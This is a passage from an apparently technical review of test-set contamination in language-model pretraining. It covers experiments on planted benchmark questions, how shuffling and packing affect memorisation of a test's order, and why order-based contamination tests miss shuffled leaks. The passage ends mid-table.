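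Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated this experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla guideline. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison and planted the others as follows:

- 8,000 questions, four times each
- 5,000 questions, 12 times each
- 2,000 questions, 36 times each
- 2,000 questions, 144 times each

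Compared with the held-out questions, accuracy was about one percentage point higher on the questions with four copies and 19 points higher on the questions with 144 copies. The effect grew with model size across four models, from 179 million to 2.7 billion weights.

A comparison with held-out questions from the same benchmarks could underestimate inflation if the planted questions also helped the model answer the held-out ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this with a matching model trained without the planted material. It answered 55.5% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the contaminated model, so there was no sign that the planted questions helped with the held-out ones.

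More concentrated contamination can raise scores on related tests. A model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points after brief continued training on data that included the answers to ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions, as about 1% of the total.

Wei and colleagues used larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from some questions being easier.

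For MMLU, they also tested whether the loss on a question can be used to tell if the model trained on it. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen planted question has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unplanted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the loss separates the two groups perfectly.

| Copies of each planted question | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
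|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy left almost no trace by this measure, although a more elaborate statistic raised the figure for the larger model to 0.58. Sixteen copies left a clearer trace in the larger model than 64 did in the smaller one. A developer who trains a larger model on the same data must therefore remove more copies to keep memorisation at the same level.

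Wei and colleagues found that training on some of a test's questions led to almost no improvement on the others, and did some harm on WinoGrande. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had not seen at all.

### More fresh text and earlier exposure

Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of adding other text while keeping the number of copies the same. The planted material, which included book passages and biographies as well as test questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly every task, models trained on the larger set showed a slower rise in memorisation as the number of copies increased. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication.

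Too little dilution may explain why a single copy sometimes matters. The models whose accuracy rose after one exposure to PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag and PIQA (both everyday reasoning) had trained on the smaller set. Its 100 billion tokens are fewer than the Chinchilla guideline recommends for the 8-billion-weight model. Developers now often train for far longer than the guideline, which should make a single copy less harmful.

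How much a model memorises also depends on when in training the copies appear. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and confined the planted material to a particular half or quarter of training. The finished model had not retained material that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when the material appeared only in the last quarter than when the same material was spread over the whole run. In tests during training, recall of passages with 256 copies rose while the model was still being trained on them, peaked at the last exposure and then declined.

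Bordt and Pawelczyk found similar forgetting for benchmark questions. They planted extra questions early in training, between one and two times the guideline amount of text, and then trained on five times that amount of other text. Most of the effect disappeared, but questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage.

Oddly, the questions with the fewest copies did too, while those with intermediate numbers did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty from the start. If so, similar differences could explain part of the one-point effect of four copies in their main experiment.

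Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training so that the model has time to forget it. This works for text that a developer has identified, such as a collection of biographies, but a developer who had identified a leaked test question would delete it. Because some leaks go unnoticed, data added near the end of training need the most careful checking.

### A whole test planted up to 3,162 times

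Most of these experiments used multiple-choice tests, in which a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few others. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require the model to write out a solution. Its test set has 5,000 problems, which come to about 1.4 million tokens with their reference solutions.

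They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on an educational web collection that had already been deduplicated. Each model received 20 tokens per weight, in line with the Chinchilla guideline. They mixed 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 replicas (full copies of the test set) into this text and shuffled the result. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of replicas, so that questions copied different numbers of times could not affect one another. This gives cleaner results than the shared runs of Bordt and colleagues but takes much more compute, which is why the models are small.

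The total number of tokens was the same at every dose, so replicas replaced ordinary text. One replica made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest model's. A hundred replicas made up 21% and 2%, respectively. The highest dose was 4.4 billion tokens, about 64% of the largest model's training data and more than the total used to train any of the other models. Doses at the upper end of the range are therefore far larger than accidental contamination could plausibly produce.

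The main measure was the share of problems where a model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. Early on, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, and they worked with the program's developers to fix it.

With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores rose to near the maximum.

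Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the models had learned any mathematics by altering the test in two ways. In one version they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and in the other they changed only the numbers and, with them, the answers. Accuracy on both versions was between 0% and 0.04% at every dose they report, up to 316 replicas, even for a model that scored close to 100% on the published test.

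This is clear evidence that the high scores came from recalling the published text. It is weaker evidence about models that can already do some mathematics, because they might solve a reworded problem by reasoning. Models this small had almost no mathematical ability to use when the wording changed.

Random sampling also disrupted the memorised solutions. At temperature 0, a program always takes the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with up to 10 replicas, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

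Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model with 316 replicas, the change lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Small risks of error add up over a long solution. If each token has a 99% chance of being the memorised one, random sampling reproduces 100 tokens in a row about 37% of the time, but 400 in a row only about 2% of the time.

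Further training could undo the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the guideline amount, adding new text while keeping the number of replicas fixed. As training went on, the loss on the test solutions fell in clean models but rose in heavily contaminated ones, because the replicas made up a shrinking share of the data. The change from falling to rising loss came at 32 replicas for models with 34 million weights and at one replica for models with 93 million.

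Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily. But the guideline sets longer training for larger models, so they also received more fresh text. The experiment does not separate the effect of model size from that of the additional text.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on worked examples, using MATH's separate set of training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 replicas, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss of models with more. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting the test solutions faster than they were learning to solve such problems. A worse test result after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model has lost memorised answers rather than become less capable.

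### Why one replica lowers the loss but barely moves the score

A single replica had almost no effect on scores, but it reduced the loss on the test solutions below what Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a clean model would reach with unlimited computing power. This seems to contradict the other results.

That estimate comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. Let C be the computation used in training, which is about 6 times the number of weights times the number of tokens, and let R be the number of replicas. The formula is

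L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E(R), the floor or irreducible error. The fitted floor was 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 with 316 replicas. Almost every contaminated model, including most of those with a single replica, had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds at every scale, extra computation on clean text could never lower the loss as far as including one copy of the test set usually did.

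However, the loss and the score measure different things. To compute the loss, a program shows the model the reference solution up to some point, records the probability the model gives the correct next token, and then continues from that token, whatever the model would have chosen. A loss of 3.594 means the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 2.7%, and a loss of 0.0347 means about 97%. To earn a point on the test, the model has to write the solution itself and reach the right answer, and an early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong.

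If one replica doubles the typical probability of a correct token from 3% to 6%, the loss falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, which is a large improvement. But the correct token will still often not be the model's first choice, so the model has almost no chance of writing out a 100-token solution. The score stays near zero until the correct token is the first choice at nearly every step, and then it rises quickly. This explains how the loss can improve from the first replica while the score doesn't rise until there are dozens more.

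The early drop in loss may not all come from memorising particular problems. A replica of the test set also gives the model 5,000 examples of how MATH problems and solutions are written, with notation and a layout that are probably uncommon in educational web pages. Fine-tuning on different problems from the same benchmark lowered the test loss of lightly contaminated models, which shows that this kind of familiarity helps. Adding the training problems to the corpus once, instead of the test problems, would show how much of the drop comes from style alone.

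The floor is also uncertain. It comes from fitting a formula with three adjustable parameters to five model sizes that span only about a hundredfold range of computation. A much larger clean model might do better than 3.594 by learning mathematics that none of the small models could learn. The result supports the claim that one replica had a large effect on the loss of these models, but it is much weaker evidence about what unlimited computation could achieve.

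Schaeffer and colleagues say their finding may conflict with work by Huang and colleagues (2024), who called word-for-word memorisation after a single exposure an illusion. One explanation they consider is that memorisation depends on a text's share of the training data. This share is also useful for comparing the planted-question experiments, whose training runs differ greatly in length, so the table divides the number of copies of each question by the number of training tokens.

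| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Copies of each question | Copies per billion tokens | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 0.01 | Higher accuracy on three evaluation sets |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 4 | 0.02 | About 1 point |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 144 | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 344 million | 6.9 billion | 10 | 1.5 | Close to none |
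| Schaeffer and colleagues | 344 million | 6.9 billion | 100 | 15 | Jump to near the maximum |

One replica in the training data of the largest MATH model equals 0.15 copies per billion tokens. A question would need about 30 copies to reach that density in the run by Bordt and Pawelczyk. A single exposure therefore gives a much higher density in a short training run than in a long one.

Density is not the only factor, though. Ten replicas of MATH barely changed the score, even at twice the density that produced a 19-point gain on multiple-choice questions. The MATH model was much smaller, and it had to write a whole solution, whereas the other model only had to favour one option.

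### What larger models might change

The jump at around 100 replicas is unlikely to hold for the models companies release, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Several findings suggest that larger models would need fewer copies. In the GPT-Neo experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of recited passages by 19 percentage points, although the sample deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages. Wei and colleagues and Bordt and Pawelczyk also found stronger effects in their larger models. In the MATH experiments, the gap in loss between contaminated and clean models widened with model size.

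A capable model may also need to remember less. The small MATH models could do little except recite a solution from start to finish. A model that can reason might recall one decisive step, or only the final answer, and work out the rest. In the SWE-bench case described earlier, GPT-5.2 needed to recall only that Django had a parameter called `edit_only`; it could write the code itself. But a capable model also solves many problems without any recall, so contamination has less room to raise its score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how memory and reasoning interact, because their models had little ability to reason.

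Larger models also train on far more text, which dilutes each copy. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a training set of that size contained 110 copies of a web page with a test question, as could happen in FineWeb, the question would have a density of about 0.007 copies per billion tokens. This is close to the level at which Wei and colleagues saw accuracy rise on some tests. If deduplication left one copy, the density would fall to about 0.00007.

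If density were all that mattered, a single copy at that level would probably have little effect. But extra model size may offset some of the dilution. The largest model in the planted-question experiments had 8 billion weights, so they don't show how much accuracy one remaining copy adds in a model with hundreds of billions.

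## How does shuffling separate the rows of an evaluation set?

A model can learn the canonical order of a test only from rows that it processes together. If a developer shuffles a large collection before packing it, consecutive rows of the same test will almost never end up side by side. Shuffling also spreads the test rows over the whole training run instead of one burst. This spreading protects the test much less, and may even raise the model's final score on it.

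### What a model can learn from neighbouring rows

Suppose row 7 of a test is a question about pens, row 8 is a question about trains, and both appear in that order in one context window. When the model predicts row 8, it can use the text of row 7, so training makes row 8 more probable after row 7. With enough repetition, the model may learn to follow the question about pens with the one about trains.

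If the two rows are in different windows, training still makes row 8 more probable, but after whatever text precedes it in its own window. The model can then memorise both questions without learning that one follows the other.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) provides indirect evidence that models use neighbouring rows. One experiment used web text sorted by crawl time, in which neighbouring documents are more closely related than in shuffled text. Letting the model use earlier documents in its context window helped a great deal, but only when training repeated the data. A model could learn the order of a test file under these conditions, although the experiment measured general performance, not recall of the order.

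A weaker link may form between rows in different windows. A training program processes many windows together as a batch and updates the weights once per batch. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted translation tests into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In one experiment, they inserted each sentence and its translation as separate examples. Scores rose more when the two were in the same batch than in different batches. Shuffling a large collection weakens this link too, because it puts most test rows in different batches.

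### Packing and attention masks

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of patient records, distinguishes two decisions that determine what a model can learn across rows. The first is packing, or which rows share a window. The second is the attention mask. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, and the mask blocks some of those tokens, which determines whether the model can use one row when it predicts another.

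With the standard causal mask, every token can attend to all earlier tokens in its window, including those from unrelated rows. An intra-document mask limits attention to earlier tokens in the same row. If each question is a separate row, a model with this mask can train on a test file in canonical order and learn nothing about the order.

Developers use these masks mainly to stop unrelated text from interfering with the model's predictions. In a comparison for the Korean model *KORMo* (2025), the intra-document mask raised the average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), adding a mask to ordinary packing raised reading comprehension from 46.71% to 47.92% but made summarisation slightly worse. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that masking reduced training speed by 4% with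 an efficient implementation, and by 32% or 52% with two simpler ones.

Large developers differ on whether to mask attention between documents. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the Llama 3 team found that masks had little effect in standard pretraining but mattered for very long sequences, and DeepSeek-V3's developers didn't use them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the same company later used them in pretraining. An outsider can't assume that masks kept a test's rows apart unless the developer documents using them.

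Packing can also cut a row in two. The simplest method joins all rows into one long stream and cuts it into windows of equal length. With windows of 8,192 tokens, about 1.2% of 100-token rows would be cut, which might separate a question from its answer. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* describes a method that avoids most cuts by choosing rows that fit together in a window. This improves training in general, but it also keeps more leaked questions intact.

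### How many neighbours survive a full shuffle

Suppose a collection has N rows, n of which come from one test, and a program shuffles them so that every order is equally likely. Row 7 has a row after it unless it comes last, so the chance that it has one is (N − 1)/N. That next row is equally likely to be any of the other N − 1 rows. The chance that row 8 directly follows row 7 is therefore

(N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N.

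A test of n rows has n − 1 pairs of consecutive rows. After a random shuffle of the whole collection of N rows, the expected number of these pairs that are still adjacent in their original order is (n − 1)/N. For a 1,000-row test in a collection of a billion rows, this is about one millionth, so the chance that any pair survives is at most about one in a million.

Test rows can also share a window without being neighbours. If each window holds w rows, any two rows share one with probability (w − 1)/(N − 1). A test with n rows has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs in a shared window is

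n(n − 1)/2 × (w − 1)/(N − 1).

With ten rows per window, this comes to about 0.0045 for the same test and collection. In more than 99.5% of shuffles, no two test rows would share a window.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. If the same 1,000 rows are in a set of 20,000, the formula gives about 225 pairs that share a window. On average, only 0.45 of these pairs are consecutive in the published test set, and half the time the later row comes first. The model would often see several test questions together and could learn their common style, but it would learn almost nothing about their order.

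Deduplication makes shuffling more effective. If the collection contains k copies of every test row, any copy of row 7 can land directly before any copy of row 8, so the expected number of neighbouring pairs that survive the shuffle is about k² times as large. If the billion-row collection has 100 copies of each test row, removing the duplicates lowers the expected number from about one in a hundred to one in a million.

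### When the test rows arrive

Kocyigit and colleagues trained their models on 155,000 batches of about 2.1 million tokens each. A test with 1,000 rows of 100 tokens would fit into one batch, so without shuffling, a model could train on the whole test in a single weight update. That update would have about a one-in-ten chance of falling in the last tenth of training. A full shuffle would spread the rows out to one every 155 batches on average, with about 100 of them in the last tenth.

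Separating the rows affects memorisation only if it matters when a model sees each row, and the first large study of the question suggested that timing does not matter. *Pythia* (2023) trained a family of models on the Pile in the same published order, prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence, and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at a constant rate. The paper concluded that placing a text at the beginning or end of training would not prevent memorisation.

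Building on this result, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) suggests placing sensitive text early in training so that developers can test for memorisation before the run ends.

However, a good Poisson fit is only weak evidence against a gradual trend. If the average number of memorised sequences per batch rose steadily from 4.5 to 5.5 over the run, the variance of the counts would be about 5.08, compared with 5 for a constant rate of five per batch. That difference would be hard to see in the overall distribution.

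Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied a more sensitive measure to the same family of models. They tracked the log-probability that a model gave to training sequences and compared it with that of held-out sequences:

memorisation = (change on trained sequences) − (change on held-out sequences).

Both changes are measured from just before the model trained on the sequences to a later checkpoint. Subtracting the second from the first removes the improvement due to the model getting better at language in general.

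By this measure, training on a sequence had the strongest immediate effect early in the run, but much of that effect later disappeared. At the end of the first epoch, memorisation was strongest for the most recent batches. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, explains both findings. The rate is high early in training, so new text changes the model more but also overwrites more of what it learned before. Later updates are smaller and overwrite less.

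In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found traces of the whole training order in finished models. They wanted a way for developers to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. Their test measures the correlation between the probability a model gives each training sequence and that sequence's position in the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model should show no correlation.

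Models tested on their own training data did show a correlation, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at the upper end, position accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking of sequences. Detecting so small an effect takes a very large sample, but it was still detectable in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model after training on another 544 billion tokens, and in small models after several reshuffled epochs.

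The test also exposed an apparent error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. According to its documentation, it was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its probabilities match the training order of the original version. Researchers who use it to study deduplication may therefore be comparing two models trained on the same duplicates.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) now treats these two studies as confirmation that models memorise data more when they see it later in training. Stella Biderman was also the lead author of *Pythia*, whose developers had expected this result but did not find it in their own experiment. The increase may not be steady, though, as *Position* also cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

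*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also reports that much of the memorisation happens early. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, almost half of the memorised samples could already be extracted halfway through training. This figure covers only samples that the model memorised, so it does not show how likely a model is to remember a text it sees early.

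### Why spreading out a test can raise its score

Kocyigit and colleagues tested how timing affects scores. They inserted translation tests either in a burst at 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or at random points between 30% and 90%. Scores jumped after each burst and then declined. In one case, an early burst of 100 copies raised the score by about 70 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. About 100,000 batches later, the gain had shrunk to about 40 points.

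Bursts of test data late in training affected final scores more than early bursts, but spreading the test data throughout training raised them the most. Kocyigit and colleagues point out that the spread-out case is the most realistic, since developers commonly randomise the order of their data.

These results come from one data order and one starting set of weights for each model size. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, may also have weakened the bursts. But clipping is common in language-model training, so it would weaken an accidental burst too.

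On this evidence, a model may score higher on a leaked test when the rows are shuffled than when they appear together in an unshuffled burst. Shuffling protects the test by breaking up its canonical order, and the next section examines whether that lowers scores.

Shuffling does not always spread a leaked test set over the whole training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that training is often split into phases, with the data shuffled within each one. If a test set leaks into the data for the final phase, all its rows appear late in training.

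### How rows stay together despite shuffling

The calculations above assume that a program shuffles individual questions across the whole collection before packing them into windows, but many pipelines work differently. The table gives the expected number of consecutive pairs, out of 999 in a 1,000-row test, that remain neighbours in the same window when each window holds ten questions.

| Arrangement | Without masks between rows | With masks |
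|---|---|---|
| Whole test file stored as a single row | About 900 | About 900 |
| Rows packed in file order, then windows shuffled | About 900 | 0 |
| Only the order of the data files shuffled | About 900 | 0 |
| Shuffle buffer of 1,000 rows | 0.45 | 0 |
| Shuffle buffer of 10,000 rows | 0.045 | 0 |
| Full shuffle of 20,000 rows | 0.045 | 0 |
| Full shuffle of 1 billion rows | 0.0000009 | 0 |

A test file stored as a single row keeps its internal order when the rows are shuffled. Masks do not help, because they block attention only between rows. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* reports that models process over 95% of pretraining tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer. An 8,192-token window holds about 80 questions of 100 tokens each. The paper also describes a later training stage with windows of 65,536 tokens, which would hold about 650 such questions in their published order.

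If a program packs consecutive rows into the same window, shuffling the windows afterwards does not separate those rows. The Pythia developers avoided this by shuffling documents before packing them.

Developers usually store large datasets in many files, called shards. Shuffling only the shards changes when the model is trained on an evaluation set but leaves the rows inside each shard in order. Mixing in a second dataset may not separate the rows enough. If a program alternates between two sources, rows 7 and 8 have another row between them but can still appear in order in the same context window.

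A program that streams data from storage can't shuffle rows it has not yet loaded, so it shuffles a small part of the dataset at a time. *Stream*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used data-loading library, describes doing this with a shuffle buffer. The program fills the buffer with rows, picks one at random for training, and replaces it with the next row from the dataset. The buffer holds 1,000 rows by default, and the page gives an example with 10,000. The program also shuffles the order of the shards.

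In a shuffle buffer of 10,000 rows, each row has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving at every step. If a 1,000-row test file enters in sequence, half its rows leave within about 7,000 steps of entering and 95% within about 30,000. The last one leaves after about 75,000 steps, which is less than 0.01% of a run through a billion-row collection. The test rows therefore still come out close together, and at the peak they make up nearly one in ten of the rows leaving the buffer.

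The buffer is better at breaking up the order. Row 7 leaves before row 8 about half the time, and row 8 then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving next. The chance that row 8 comes directly after row 7 is therefore about 1 in 20,000, the same as in a full shuffle of 20,000 rows. In general, a buffer mixes a short file about as well as a full shuffle of twice as many rows as the buffer holds, however large the collection is.

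A shuffling program produces the same order every time it starts from the same number, called a seed. Hugging Face's library changes the seed between epochs only if the developer gives it the current epoch number by calling `set_epoch`. Otherwise, rows that share a window by chance share one in every epoch, as all 225 pairs of test rows would in the 20,000-row example. With a new seed, each of those pairs has only about a 1-in-2,200 chance of sharing a window again in the next epoch. If the program packs the rows once at the start and then shuffles only the finished windows, a new seed doesn't change which rows share a window.

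Some developers deliberately put related text together. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) places similar documents in the same context window, which improved reading comprehension by 15% and learning from examples in the prompt by 8%. But questions from the same test often resemble each other in format and topic, so the method could bring them back together after a shuffle. They would not necessarily return to their published order, though some neighbouring questions probably would if the test file groups its questions by topic. Masks between documents would stop the model from reading one question while processing another, but they would also defeat the method's purpose of teaching it to read across documents.

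Packing code by repository carries a similar risk. If a benchmark stores each task in a numbered file and a program joins the files in filename order, the tasks return to canonical order. If the program then treats the joined repository as one document, even an intra-document attention mask lets the model attend from each task to the ones before it.

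## Does losing the original order lower the inflated score?

Losing the original order probably doesn't lower the inflated score by much. A model that trains on a leaked test can learn both the order of the rows and the answers to the questions. Shuffling prevents it from learning the order, but most evaluations need only the answers. In the most direct experiment so far, a test set scattered among other text raised scores almost as much as the same set inserted whole. However, shuffling defeats one of the few methods for proving contamination without access to the training data.

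### A statistical test for memory of the order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that uses only the log-probability a model gives to a text. It needs no access to the model's training data or weights.

The test relies on a property called exchangeability. A dataset with rows x₁, …, xₙ is exchangeable if every order of those rows is equally likely:

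p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every permutation π.

A set of quiz questions has this property if its makers shuffled it before publishing. A set with numbered questions does not, because a model that was never trained on the file can still predict that question 8 comes after question 7.

If a model has not trained on an exchangeable test set, the canonical order should look like any other order to it. The simplest way to check this is a permutation test. An auditor computes the log-probability of the whole set in canonical order, does the same for m random shuffles, and counts the shuffles that score higher. The p-value, or the chance of so high a rank without contamination, is

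p = (1 + number of shuffles that score higher) / (m + 1).

The p-value from m shuffles can never fall below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 shuffles for each of 27 combinations of model and benchmark. After correction for multiple testing, its significance threshold is 0.00037, which requires at least about 2,700 shuffles to reach.

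The permutation test also requires the canonical order to beat nearly every shuffle. A model may favour some shuffles for unrelated reasons, for instance because they put duplicate questions side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which works on small parts of the dataset:

1. The auditor divides the published file into r shards of consecutive rows, such as 50 shards of 20 rows.
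2. For each shard, the auditor computes the log-probability of the rows in canonical order.
3. The auditor shuffles the rows within the shard several times and averages the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. The difference between the two is the shard's statistic: sᵢ = log p(canonical order) − average log p(shuffled orders).
5. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average of these differences is greater than zero by more than chance would explain. It uses t = s̄ / (d/√r), where s̄ is the average and d is the standard deviation of the r differences.

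Suppose the canonical order beats the average shuffle by 3 units of log-probability per shard, with a standard deviation of 6. With 50 shards, t is about 3.5 and the p-value is about one in 2,000. The canonical order doesn't need to score higher than the average shuffle in every shard, only on average across them. The number of shuffles doesn't set a minimum p-value, so 50 per shard are plenty. Oren and colleagues found little benefit beyond 25.

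### How many copies the order test needs

To find out how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten test sets, most with about 1,000 rows. They had first put each set into a random order to make sure it was exchangeable. The table shows the results for the sets with 1 and 10 copies.

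| Test set | Rows | Copies | p-value, permutation test | p-value, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | Too small to compute |

The sharded test did not detect the sets with a single copy, but it gave very strong evidence of contamination for those with ten. For all four sets with 50 or 100 copies, the p-value was too small to compute. In a second experiment with 1, 2, 4 and 7 copies, the test detected some of the sets with two copies, and the threshold for detection was around four.

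They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. Nearly all the results were negative. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have seen most of these test sets more than two to ten times.

That conclusion is too strong. The threshold of four copies comes from a short training run. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, it would take about 3,000 copies to make up the same share of the data, although a larger model might learn the order from fewer. The result also applies only to test sets that stayed in canonical order. A model could have trained on every question a hundred times in shuffled order and still have passed.

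### Why deduplication and shuffling hide the leak

Deduplication weakens the signal by reducing the number of copies. If a training collection contains ten identical test files and a program keeps one, the model trains on the order once, and the test no longer detects it reliably. If each question is a separate row and the program keeps one of its ten copies at random, it also breaks up the order. Rows 7 and 8 stay together only if both kept copies come from the same file, which has a one-in-ten chance.

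A full shuffle removes the signal altogether. Suppose the makers of a benchmark published it in random order, and a developer then shuffled its rows into the training data. The training order has no connection with the published order, so for the model the published order is no different from the random shuffles that the auditor compares it with. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test will therefore flag this model 5% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. This holds even if the training data contains hundreds of copies of each row.

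Shuffling helps or hinders the auditor depending on who does it. Oren and colleagues urge benchmark makers to shuffle their datasets before release and announce it, because this makes the test valid. If a model developer then reshuffles the rows, the test loses its power. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a different way to prove that a model trained on a dataset, describes canonical order as a strong assumption that often fails.

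A model can memorise a test set almost perfectly and still pass the order test. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two models on the test sets of three benchmarks for 36 epochs, using a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, and then applied the order test.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value, order test |
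|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 0.0000002 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 0.14 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 0.0000006 |

The order test missed four of the six contaminated models, though these models had still memorised the text. When given an MMLU question, the contaminated Llama model reproduced the original answer options with 73% accuracy, compared with 10% for the clean model. If the training program processed each question separately, or reshuffled the rows in every epoch, the models had no order to learn. That would explain the four misses but not the two detections on MathQA, whose cause is unclear.

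In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) tested whether models had memorised the order of a benchmark's rows. They showed a model one row and four others, and asked which of the four came next in the original file. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on eight benchmarks. Guessing gives 25% on average, and with 100 questions per benchmark, a score has to reach about 34% to stand out from chance.

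The models scored close to chance on most benchmarks. Llama 3, for instance, scored between 20% and 33% on everything except IMDB, a collection of film reviews, where it reached 77% on the training portion and 86% on the test portion. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also did well on IMDB. These high scores may not come from memorisation, because a model can guess the next review from its content if neighbouring reviews discuss the same film or share the same verdict.

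On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the three models chose the next task correctly 24% to 36% of the time. But when Samuel and colleagues asked them to pick out the original wording of a task from slightly altered versions, the models succeeded 83% to 90% of the time. This suggests that the models knew the tasks without knowing their order, although the altered versions often read less naturally, which could have helped the models identify the original.

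### The same test set, whole and scattered

These results show that a model can learn the answers without learning the order, but not whether seeing the rows together would raise its score. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on this question with GPT-2 Large, an English language model from 2019.

Palavalli et al. continued the model's pretraining on a mixture of a test set and 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They kept the test set in one block in the "verbatim" version and shuffled its rows among the web text in the "distribution" version. They then fine-tuned each model on separate training questions from the same benchmark and measured its score on the test set.

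Two of their benchmarks test question answering. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the Children's Book Test (CBT) contains multiple-choice questions about story passages. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Each figure is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of about one point.

| Text added before fine-tuning | SQuAD | CBT |
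|---|---|---|
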